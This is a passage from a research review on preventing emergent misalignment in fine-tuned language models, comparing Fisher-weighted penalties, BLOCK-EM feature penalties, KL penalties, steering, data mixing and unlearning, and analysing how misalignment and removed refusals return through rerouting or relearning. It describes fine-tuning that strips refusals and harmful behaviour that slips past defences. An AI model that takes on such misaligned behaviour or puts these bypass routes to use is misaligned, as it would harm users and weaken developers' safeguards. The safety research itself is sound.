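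The same measurements indicate how entangled hazardous and ordinary abilities are. The overlap between hazardous and ordinary directions was between 0.19 and 0.32, on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and perpendicular sets score 0. Das and Roy describe this as partial separation. Two unrelated sets of the same sizes would overlap by less than 0.02 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so hazardous questions share far more with ordinary text than chance would produce.

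### From data to behaviour

Comparing two importance scores can also be used to target harmful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues' rule for deleting weights is close to SSD's, but it compares rankings instead of taking a ratio, and it suppressed much of the harmful output in their models. Preservation data serves the same purpose in both settings. Both methods made their worst errors where the target most resembled what had to be kept. SSD had trouble with pictures of the sea, and pruning damaged answers to benign questions on sensitive subjects.

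SSD's central assumption, that the target depends on memorised details that little else uses, transfers less well. A tendency to give dangerous advice applies even to questions the model has never seen, and it shares many weights with good advice. It will therefore depend heavily on weights like the second one in the worked example, which SSD doesn't change. Facts about one person fit the assumption much better, but even there LACUNA gives evidence that unlearning methods rarely change the weights where the facts were planted.

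Some failures are also acceptable when forgetting a class but not when suppressing harmful answers. A classifier that has forgotten rockets may label a rocket as anything else, so the weights that raised the "rocket" score and those that lowered it can both safely be changed. Fisher scores have no sign, so they can't tell the two apart. This does little harm in the classifier, but with harmful answers it puts safeguards at risk. A model that produces nonsense in place of a harmful answer isn't useful either. *Selective Amnesia* handles this better because its user chooses what replaces the unwanted output. For a language model, the replacement could be a good answer to the same question, with the EWC penalty protecting everything else.

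The standard of success also changes. An unlearned classifier should match one retrained without the removed data, and forgetting more than retraining would is a fault because it can reveal which data was removed. Nobody can retrain a large language model without its capacity for bad advice, because no identifiable part of the data produced it. The earlier checkpoint can serve as the reference only when the harmful behaviour came from fine-tuning. The automatic rule for α has the same problem, because it requires the target's share of the training data.

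WMDP measures hazardous knowledge. A model could lose its knowledge of hazardous biology and remain willing to help with whatever it still knows, or keep all its knowledge and refuse to use it. MANSU and LOCUS show that Fisher or weight-times-gradient scores can help remove such knowledge. Their results don't show whether these scores can help change willingness, which is closer to what goes wrong in emergent misalignment. The matched pairs in LOCUS may be the most useful part to borrow, since scoring a behaviour needs the same kind of close comparison between target and preservation data.

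## Penalties applied during fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues changed the weights once, before fine-tuning began. A penalty instead leaves the starting weights unchanged and acts at every training step. Researchers have long used importance scores in such penalties to preserve a model's existing behaviour. Hardly anyone has used them to suppress harmful behaviour, and the best evidence that this could work comes from a method that penalises features rather than weights.

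### Removing a bias under EWC

An early example is *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021), which used EWC while training a bias out of fact-checking classifiers. Each classifier reads a claim and a passage from Wikipedia, then decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. Classifiers trained on FEVER, a large dataset for this task, could often guess the label from the wording of the claim alone.

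Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned the classifiers on about 700 balanced examples, in which every claim appears once with a supporting passage and once with a refuting one. The wording of the claim is then no help. The Fisher scores came from the original task and the anchor was the biased model, so the new examples had to remove the bias while the penalty protected everything else. These are the accuracies for two of the classifiers, averaged over five runs:

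| Training | BERT, original task | BERT, balanced test | RoBERTa, original task | RoBERTa, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| No penalty | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Same penalty on every weight | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Training on both datasets mixed | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |

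For BERT, EWC prevented about 42% of the loss on the original task but reduced the gain on the balanced test by about 16%. Thorne and Vlachos describe this reduction as not significant, but for BERT it is about six times its standard error. One possible reason is that relying on the bias improves performance on the original data, so the Fisher scores also protect weights that the bias depends on. EWC still gave a better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning across a range of settings. Mixing the datasets was also competitive. With RoBERTa, it achieved most of the gain on the balanced test without reducing performance on the original task.

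The best λ for these models was 10⁷, far outside the range most people would try. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, attribute the need for such large values to the near-zero gradients of trained models. In one of their experiments, 85.9% of the nonzero Fisher scores were below 10⁻¹⁰, and EWC had no effect until λ reached about 10⁵.

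They also replaced every Fisher score with 1. The best λ fell from 10⁷ to 0.01, and accuracy on the earlier task fell from 79.3% to 75.9%, compared with 74.9% without a penalty. The scores therefore helped, but part of the gain on the earlier task reflects a trade-off, since accuracy on the new task was lower with the scores (86.3%) than without them (88.0%). Comparing weighted and unweighted penalties requires a separate search for λ for each, over many orders of magnitude, because otherwise a penalty that is too weak will look like one that doesn't work.

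### AlignGuard-LoRA

In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) use a Fisher penalty to preserve the safety of language models during fine-tuning. Their method, which shares the paper's name, penalises movement away from the model's safety-trained weights. This is easy with LoRA because the adapter's contribution starts at zero, so any penalty on its size is a penalty on distance from the original model.

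The method computes the empirical Fisher matrix F and takes its m leading eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U. It then splits the adapter's weight change ΔW into an "alignment-critical" part, ΔW_A = UUᵀΔW, and a task part, ΔW_T, which is the remainder. Training minimises

L_task + λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² + λ_T‖H^½ΔW_T‖² + λ_C[αR + (1 − α)G]

The second term is the Fisher penalty. The third term stabilises the task part and can include a weighting matrix H. R and G are "collision" penalties, which discourage the two parts from changing the same coordinates or pointing in similar directions.

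F comes from gradients of the task loss, however, so its leading directions are the ones that the new task is most sensitive to. Das and colleagues tested whether these directions also affect safety, and found that even small changes along them made the model refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests. But the directions could matter just as much to everything else, as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found for the leading directions of alignment training.

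Das and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 with 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. They report that it cut the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, while task performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning. The 50% figure is the best case, and the average could be much lower. In their main ablation, they add the components one at a time but measure task accuracy rather than safety, so it can't show how much of the safety benefit comes from the Fisher term. A penalty of the same strength on random directions would be a useful comparison.

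The evidence on general forgetting is weaker still. Das and colleagues fitted curves to the rise in pretraining loss and treated a drop in fitting error, from 0.48 to 0.31 on scientific papers, as a sign of better retention. A smaller fitting error only means the losses follow the curve more closely.

### The missing experiment and its near misses

AlignGuard-LoRA uses a clean model as its anchor, but its importance scores don't come from harmful behaviour. No published experiment seems to have scored weights on harmful behaviour and then penalised their movement away from a clean model.

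Some methods have one half of the design. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* computes Fisher scores from the target data, but anchors the weights to the model that still has the unwanted knowledge. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) finds neurons linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and freezes all the others. Good training data can then correct the selected neurons, but harmful data would concentrate all the learning in the neurons most closely tied to the bad behaviour.

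*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses one mask to protect general knowledge and another to keep the intervention small while a model unlearns unsafe outputs. On Qwen2.5-3B, a random mask did badly on every measure, so the choice of weights mattered. However, the method removes harmful behaviour that a model already has, so the result provides little evidence about whether a penalty can stop fine-tuning from adding it.

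*Antibody* (2026) addresses prevention. It first prepares the model so that the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat, which makes their gradients small, and then gives harmful examples less weight during fine-tuning. It needs this second step because many small harmful updates can still add up.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the most discouraging evidence about weight penalties. It identifies a small set of activation directions associated with a misaligned persona. Removing these directions from the activations on every forward pass during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient had no effect.

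A likely reason is that the original model contains weights that write the persona into its activations. Suppose one weight controls whether a hidden unit fires and another maps the unit's output to the persona direction. A filter that blocks changes in the persona direction protects the second weight, but training can still raise the first, so the unit fires more often and the persona appears. Fisher scores would at least cover both weights, because the output depends on both, so this result doesn't rule out a Fisher penalty.

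Orgad and colleagues prevented much emergent misalignment by deleting weights from the original model, but this is limited evidence that penalising changes to those weights would also prevent it. A penalty would keep the weights at their original values, where they still work, and fine-tuning could bring them into use by changing other weights.

Some evidence suggests that training can also deliberately move a behaviour to other neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses this to make refusals more robust. The method freezes the neurons that refusals depend on most and gradually prunes them while training continues, so the model has to learn to refuse through other neurons. It then restores the pruned neurons. If refusals can be moved this way, harmful behaviour probably can be too.

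### How BLOCK-EM chooses its features

The closest thing to a test of the reversed idea is BLOCK-EM, in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features instead of weights. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used an existing autoencoder for the output of layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 131,000 features. They made a misaligned copy of the model by fine-tuning it on incorrect financial advice, and then narrowed the features down in stages using 44 prompts:

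1. They compared the average activation of every feature in the two models and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They tested whether these features cause misalignment. Adding a feature's direction to the clean model's activations should make it misbehave, and pushing the misaligned copy the other way should make it behave better. They kept up to 40 of the risen features and 40 of the fallen ones.
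3. They varied the strength of the push for each remaining feature and recorded the largest effect that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The 20 best features formed the final set.

Unlike a Fisher score, these tests measure behaviour after actually making the change, which is more reliable but much slower. They are too slow to run on billions of individual weights, and even with features, the first stage had to discard more than 99% of them using correlation alone.

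### The one-sided penalty

During the real fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the clean model reads the same examples. Let z be a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the clean copy. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

and for features that fall with misalignment it is max(0, z₀ − z)². The method adds these up over the 20 features, averages over the tokens of the answers and multiplies by λ. If a harmful feature has an activation of 2 in the clean model, raising it to 3 costs 1 and lowering it to 1 costs nothing. EWC would penalise both changes equally.

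Penalising a feature also avoids a weakness of the diagonal Fisher penalty. In the earlier illustration, spreading a change over 1,000 weights cut the penalty by a factor of 1,000. Here, if many weights each raise the feature slightly, the penalty depends on the total rise, however many weights contribute. For small changes, it behaves like a penalty that uses the full matrix for that feature. Fine-tuning can still get around the penalty by using a different feature.

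### What BLOCK-EM achieved in one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained models for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad advice and tested them on 29 prompts not used to choose the features. Two other language models judged the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. With λ at 1,000, misalignment was 21%, with almost no added incoherence. With λ at 100,000, it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

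Much of that incoherence seems to come from the layers above the penalty, which keep adapting to the bad advice while the penalty restrains the layers below it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its normal level.

The next experiments used the 20 features from the financial model during fine-tuning on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Averaged over six domains, with λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Both changes are small, but the abstract's claim of "no degradation" is overstated. Repeating the procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B also greatly reduced misalignment.

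"Performance" here means giving the bad advice in the training data. This is a demanding test because the penalty has to separate narrow from broad bad behaviour. The test doesn't show how the penalty would affect a harmless task that needs the blocked features.

A larger set of 42 features did better still, but the paper gives three different accounts of its results. The reported reduction in misalignment is between 95% and 98%, and the reported gain in task performance is either 25% or 40%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared 15 sets, so some of this set's lead may be luck.

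### Was it these features?

Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment. This control is weaker than it looks because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on most text. If a feature's activation never rises, its penalty is zero whatever λ is. Random features that are active about as often as the chosen ones would be a fairer control.

A stricter control penalised the 20 features whose activation had changed most, selected without the causal tests. This reduced misalignment only partly. Selecting features by importance score carries a similar risk, since a large change or high sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a feature causes the behaviour.

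The penalty's effectiveness also depended on the direction in which features changed. Randomly swapping which features counted as rising and which as falling made the penalty much less effective, as did using only one of the two groups. A weight penalty based on Fisher scores starts without information about direction.

The number of features mattered more than any single feature. Misalignment dropped sharply when the set grew from 10 to 13 features, although the three added features had little effect by themselves. Apparently, several routes can produce the behaviour even within one layer, and most of them must be blocked. All these results come from a single pass through the data, and misalignment returns with longer training.

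### Simpler defences

Most developers would rather not train an autoencoder. Kaczér and colleagues compared options that a company could add to an existing fine-tuning service:

- An output-distance penalty adds the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on the training examples.
- A feature-distance penalty, LDIFS, does the same for the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.
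- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Since the direction is already present, training has less reason to strengthen it.
- Inoculation prompting puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt during training, on similar reasoning.
- Data mixing adds ordinary good answers, here equal to 5% of the training data.

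Another version of data mixing selected which examples to mix in. It scored each good answer by how much worse several misaligned models predicted it than the aligned model did, then removed refusals and kept the highest-scoring answers. The misaligned models were trained on data from other domains, so the selection didn't require knowing the new training data.

The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column shows the rate of bad answers on the training subject, which would ideally be as high as it is without a defence.

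| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Output distance (KL) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random data mixing | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected data mixing | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

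Selected data mixing is the best choice if the model must still learn its task, and steering or KL is better if coherence matters more. The feature-distance penalty had no effect, even on the narrow task, which suggests that it was too weak at every strength tried. BLOCK-EM shows that a feature penalty can work when it is strong and selective.

Each score in the table comes from a single run, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. The ranking also changed with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, selected mixing cut broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, a smaller relative reduction. Steering cut it to 0.6%, but narrow misalignment also fell from 44.4% to 13.1%, so the model mostly failed to learn its task.

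These methods can also hurt performance on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the KL penalty kept accuracy at 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. When a smaller model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, normal training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with steering at the strength used above lowered it to 38%. Mixing in 5% good data left accuracy at 91%.

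Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off for BLOCK-EM than for KL, steering or inoculation prompting, but their comparison doesn't include data mixing. BLOCK-EM's 93% reduction and the 94% that Kaczér and colleagues report for selected mixing come from different models, prompts and judges, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

### What a weight penalty would have to beat

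The KL penalty is a particularly strong alternative to EWC. For small weight changes, it amounts to a penalty with the full Fisher matrix. EWC uses only the diagonal of that matrix, so on the same data it is a rougher approximation of the KL penalty that takes less compute.

A weight penalty may have an advantage over a KL penalty because it can use different data. Kaczér and colleagues measured KL on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty discouraged the answers that the model was supposed to learn. That probably explains the lost narrow learning and the failure on the algebra problems. Importance scores can instead be computed on general questions, where only the broad misbehaviour appears. But a developer could also measure KL on those questions. With LoRA this needs no second model, because switching the adapter off gives the original model's predictions. To be worth using, a weight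 penalty would then have to work as well as KL on the same questions, with less computation.

Some alternatives take even less computation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. A weight penalty that removed three-quarters of the misalignment with a similar loss of task performance would be hard to justify.

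Editing the training signal can also reduce harmful behaviour. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored each word or word piece in the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, then trained a fresh model with the highest-scoring ones left out of the loss. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, while leaving out an equal number at random had no effect. In Llama, the high-scoring words seemed to reflect how confidently the bad advice was worded more than its subject. The method needs a full training run first, as does any importance score that relies on a misaligned copy.

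### A direct test

A test of the reversed idea could reuse most of BLOCK-EM's design. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of a clean model on bad financial advice, then collect the copy's misaligned answers to general questions as target data. The clean model's answers to the same questions would be the preservation data. The answers in both sets should match in length to avoid the distortion that *An Emergent Mirage* found.

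The next step is to compute both sets of scores and select the weights that rank high on the target data and low on the preservation data. Fisher scores change as the weights move, so it would be sensible to average them over several points between the clean model and the misaligned copy. The researchers would then fine-tune the clean model on a different subject, such as bad medical advice, with a penalty on the selected weights. Changing the subject tests whether the scores capture broad misbehaviour or just bad financial advice.

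With LoRA, the penalty has to apply to the combined weight change. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, adapted EWC to a shared adapter in this way. Zheng and colleagues prove that penalising the adapter's two matrices separately is generally not equivalent. For a single weight, adapter entries of 1 and 1 produce the same change as entries of 2 and 0.5, but the sum of their squares is 2 in one case and 4.25 in the other. Separate scores also fail at the start of training. LoRA usually begins with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so every weight in A would look unimportant. The objective should therefore be

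L_task + (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ (s(BA)ᵢⱼ)²

where Tᵢⱼ is the target score of a selected weight and zero for the others. A second version could copy BLOCK-EM's one-sided penalty and resist only movement towards the misaligned copy's value.

The controls matter more than the exact formula:

| Comparison run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Same scores shuffled within each row of a matrix | Whether the exact choice of weights matters |
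| Equal penalty on every weight | Whether importance scores help at all |
| Scores from preservation data only | Whether ordinary EWC is enough |
| KL penalty on the target questions | Whether the diagonal approximation loses too much |
| Lower learning rate or early stopping | Whether the penalty only slows training |
| Selected data mixing | Whether the method is worth using |

The researchers should tune λ or its equivalent separately for each run, using questions excluded from the final evaluation. They should compare the methods when the models have learned the narrow task equally well, since any method that prevents the model from learning will also prevent misalignment. They should repeat the runs with several random seeds, and measure coherence, refusals of benign questions on sensitive subjects, and performance on harmless tasks such as the swapped algebra. Recording how much of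 the weight change falls outside the penalised set would show whether learning had spread there.

The shuffled scores are the most informative control. If the real scores reduced misalignment more than the shuffled ones at the same level of narrow learning, they would contain useful information about where the behaviour comes from. If both did equally well, the penalty would only be slowing learning in general, and a lower learning rate would have the same effect with less computation.

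## Whether the behaviour returns with further training

A harmful behaviour that is absent when training stops may come back if training continues. If a penalty is still active, training can reach the behaviour by a route that the penalty doesn't cover (rerouting). After a one-off edit, such as deleting weights, nothing continues to suppress the behaviour, so training can rebuild what the edit removed (relearning).

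Rerouting and relearning need different evidence. To demonstrate rerouting, an experiment has to show the behaviour returning while the penalised weights or features stay where the penalty holds them, and then find what produces the behaviour instead. In relearning, the return itself proves little, because a network can learn almost any behaviour from enough examples. The speed of the return is more informative, because if an edited model recovers an ability much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the edit did not fully remove the ability.

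### Longer training under BLOCK-EM

BLOCK-EM is the most thorough study of rerouting. Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning on bad financial advice for several epochs, with the same penalty on the same features. In the one-epoch runs, the learning rate had fallen steadily to zero. In the longer runs, they held it constant at half the earlier starting value, so each epoch allowed about as much change as the original single pass.

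Misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers to the test questions were misaligned after two epochs. After one epoch, the rate had been 40% without a penalty and 21% with λ at only 1,000, so the penalty had probably lost much of its effect by the end of the second epoch.

Two epochs of training were enough to bring the behaviour back, even though the data rewarded it only indirectly. It was rewarded at all because a general tendency to give bad answers also helps to predict bad financial advice.

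The penalty term stayed near zero throughout training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the blocked features had not become active again. But the penalty was computed on the financial answers in the dataset, while the misalignment appeared on general questions. The features could have stayed inactive on the training data and become active elsewhere. Measuring their activations on the test questions would show whether this happened.

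### What brought the misalignment back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- **Feature drift:** the model's internal representations change until the autoencoder's features no longer mean what they did, so the penalty restrains the wrong things.
- **Incomplete coverage:** other directions at layer 20 can also carry misalignment, and the penalty leaves them free.
- **Downstream bypass:** layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't affect, learn to produce misaligned answers from a harmless state at layer 20.

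To check for drift, they measured how accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations at layer 20. Its accuracy remained stable, which is evidence against a wholesale change in the representations. It is weak evidence about individual features, though, because the later layers determine what each direction does, so a feature's role could change while reconstruction stayed accurate. A more direct test would be to steer the model with the original 20 features after the misalignment had returned. If those features still controlled the behaviour as before, drift would be an unlikely explanation.

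Layers 21 to 32 were frozen during the longer runs to test for downstream bypass. Misalignment still returned, so it can return without changes in those layers. The same freeze had worked very well in one epoch of training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used activation patching to investigate where the misalignment arose. They ran the clean model and the two-epoch model on the same text and copied some of the clean model's activations into the two-epoch model. They first copied only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time. Copying at early layers reduced misalignment more than copying at late ones. They call this weak evidence. Another reason for caution is that late copies would have a small effect wherever the misalignment arose, because they change very little that the rest of the model can use, while an early copy changes everything that later layers compute about the prompt.

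The next experiment copied the clean activation at layer 20 for each token as the model generated its answer. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, although layers 21 to 32 were unchanged. Those layers evidently can't produce the misalignment by themselves, so it depends on something at or before layer 20. Because the copy replaces the whole activation, the experiment can't show which directions carried the misalignment.

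To look for those directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search, this time comparing the two-epoch model with the clean one. They found a new set of 20 features at layer 20 that could steer behaviour. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could induce in the clean model to the misalignment it could remove from the misaligned one. The new features averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Part of the gap may be because the two-epoch model had less misalignment to remove. The lower average is also consistent with the penalty having blocked the strongest routes to misalignment, so that training strengthened the next best ones.

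If coverage was the problem, blocking more features should help. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long runs with 100 features drawn from both the original search and the new one. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20 across epochs and penalty strengths, but the protection was only partly restored. The improvement may have come from the set's size, which mattered far more in their one-epoch experiments than which model the features came from. Testing 100 features from the original search alone would show whether the rediscovered ones helped beyond making the set larger.

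Incomplete coverage is still the best-supported explanation, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude. The patching and rediscovery results come from one checkpoint with a moderately strong penalty, so they may not hold for the strongest penalties.

An importance-weighted penalty on individual weights would probably be easier to get around. Training could restore the behaviour through other features, as it did here, or strengthen the original features by spreading the change over many weights.

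### Freezing the weights behind refusals

An earlier experiment had already suggested that constraining important weights isn't enough. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that scored highest for refusals in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. They then measured how many harmful requests the model no longer refused:

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
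|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped considerably with 10 examples, but with 50 or more it made little difference, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. The data contained no harmful answers, so slightly more training was enough to remove refusals without any reward for harm.

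Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. Training may instead weaken other weights that detect harmful requests, so that the frozen weights no longer receive the signal that triggers them. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it measured behaviour without tracing how the fine-tuned model produced it.

The result is also only indirect evidence about suppressing harm, because Wei and colleagues tried to preserve a good behaviour. Training can break a good behaviour by disrupting any step in the computation that produces it. To bring back a suppressed behaviour, training has to build or strengthen a complete route to it, which may be harder. BLOCK-EM shows that training can bring back a suppressed behaviour, though it took thousands of examples of bad advice.

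### Relearning a deleted concept

Relearning had already been seen in smaller models. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained models to label names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half. They then retrained the models on the same task, which directly rewarded the deleted ability.

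In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score for labelling names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after deletion. It recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and 0.928 after eight. The representation of place names had moved towards earlier layers. It often reappeared in neurons that had previously responded to words with similar meanings, and they then responded to a mixture of the old and new concepts.

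The control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. In DistilGPT2, deleting the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently missed the neurons this model needed most. After two epochs of retraining, the model with the targeted deletion had passed its original score, while the one with the random deletion had reached only 0.330. Lo and colleagues see the fast recovery as a distinctive result of deleting concept neurons, but the model that recovered quickly also had much less to recover. The experiment is good evidence that a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it does so faster when the deletion is well targeted.

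### Recovery after deleting harmful weights

Orgad and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning their pruned models on a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers. This is a severe test because every example trains the models to do what the pruning suppressed. Their closer analysis shows that the models only partly recovered the ability to produce harmful answers, although the researchers summarise it as largely restored.

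The automatic classifier they used elsewhere overstated the recovery. When they asked for a tool to generate fake business reviews, the unpruned model described the tool's functions in detail, while the pruned model gave a name and a one-sentence description. The classifier scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81. When they asked for a poem praising genocide, the unpruned model complied and the pruned model condemned the killings, but the condemnation scored higher (0.47 versus 0.36).

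Orgad and colleagues therefore used another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. After fine-tuning, the median score for the unpruned models was 9 in all three cases. The pruned models scored lower, and many more of their answers fell between 1 and 4. These low-scoring answers often had the form of a harmful answer, such as numbered steps on the right topic, but no usable content.

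A small set of examples can't teach a model the facts behind many different kinds of harmful answer. Most of the relevant knowledge must therefore have survived the deletion, and fine-tuning made it accessible again. It's less clear why recovery was incomplete. The deletion may have destroyed some information, or the model may have needed more training to combine what survived. Longer fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had lost only the ability to combine the information should keep improving.

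The new behaviour could also depend on the same weights as the old one. A deleted weight can grow back, because its gradient doesn't depend on its own value. Holding the deleted weights at zero during fine-tuning would show whether the model can recover without them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives an example of the behaviour returning to its original location. Three methods of editing a finished model's weights failed to remove its misaligned disposition. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activation pattern associated with the persona formed again within the directions that the edit had cleared. BLOCK-EM's active penalty had pushed training towards other features, whereas an edit does not prevent the pattern from forming again in the original directions.

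### How long LOCUS delays recovery

LOCUS, the unlearning method that combines projection with weight-times-gradient scores, resists relearning better than simpler methods. Das and Roy fine-tuned unlearned models on 100 new questions about hazardous biology and measured accuracy as training continued. Qwen3-8B had scored 64.8% before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After 25 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
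|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 38.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After 25 steps, the model unlearned by gradient ascent had regained 85% of its lost accuracy, and the LOCUS model had regained 25%. By step 100, these figures were 99% and 76%. The other two models tested with LOCUS had each regained about 74% by then. Accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended, so Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS delays recovery, which the data support.

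The projection may explain much of the delay. Gradient ascent changes many weights slightly, and a few steps in the opposite direction can undo those changes. LOCUS makes entire matrices less responsive to certain inputs, so fine-tuning has to rebuild that response. The experiment can't show how much the weight-times-gradient scores contributed, because it compared only the complete LOCUS method with the others.

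Das and Roy also tested whether the unlearned model still contained the knowledge, by training linear classifiers to read it from the activations. In the middle layers that LOCUS had edited, the classifiers were only about 31.5% accurate, when guessing would give 25%. For two of the rival methods, they were still 67% to 68% accurate. Das and Roy took this as a sign that LOCUS erases the knowledge instead of hiding it. But the model regained three-quarters of its lost accuracy when trained on 100 questions, which probably couldn't have taught it the answers to the rest. Much of the knowledge must have remained in a form or a place that the classifiers couldn't detect.

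The best comparison would be a model that had never learned the material. If it stayed near 25% after fine-tuning on the same questions, all of the LOCUS model's gain would come from surviving knowledge. Forgotten information can also return when the training data don't contain it. In LACUNA, some forgotten personal details leaked after fine-tuning on other people's profiles.

### Wider coverage

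BLOCK-EM's results with a set of 100 features show that penalising more of the possible routes helps against rerouting. However, larger sets tended to make the model learn its assigned task less well, and a strong penalty on a large set could make training unstable. Large sets worked best with weaker penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest extending the penalty to several layers. They tried moving it to the last layer, where it was much less effective, both in one epoch and in longer runs. The autoencoder for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model, which may account for part of the difference. Penalising several layers together would be a more relevant test. They also suggest adjusting λ during training, but a larger λ would probably do little by itself. If the penalised features are already close to their original values, a stronger penalty on them doesn't stop the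 behaviour from returning by other routes.

The persona-subspace experiment shows that broad coverage can interfere with learning the fine-tuning task. Removing the whole subspace during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment and made answers more coherent, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data taught. This doesn't matter if the narrow behaviour is also unwanted, but a company whose customers need their models to learn a task couldn't use such a defence.

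The KL penalty acts on the model's answers, so it applies regardless of which internal route produces them. Training can still change the answers to questions that the penalty doesn't measure.

### Recomputing scores during training

A penalty computed once covers only the routes to the harmful behaviour that were available at the start. Updating the penalty could catch new routes, and BLOCK-EM's second feature search was in effect one such update. But that search needed a model that had already become misaligned, and the researchers then had to restart from the clean model. Further rounds would probably find still weaker features, and the growing set of features would restrict ordinary learning more.

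Weight scores would be easier to update. A developer could pause training at intervals, recompute the scores on the same harmful answers, and resume training with the clean model still as the anchor.

Recomputing the importance scores helps only if the behaviour has come to depend on different weights. In the spreading illustration, each weight's sensitivity stays constant, so recomputing the scores would give the same penalty and leave the same low-penalty route open. Updating the scores corrects for change over time, but not for the interactions between weights that a diagonal penalty ignores.

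There is little evidence on whether updating the parameter selection during training helps. *Storage Is Not Strategy* found almost no gain from recomputing it late in a run, but its unlearning runs were short and their data didn't reward the forgotten knowledge. A useful test would train on bad advice for several epochs, once with a fixed penalty and once with an updated one, and compare how long each delays misalignment.

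### Stopping early

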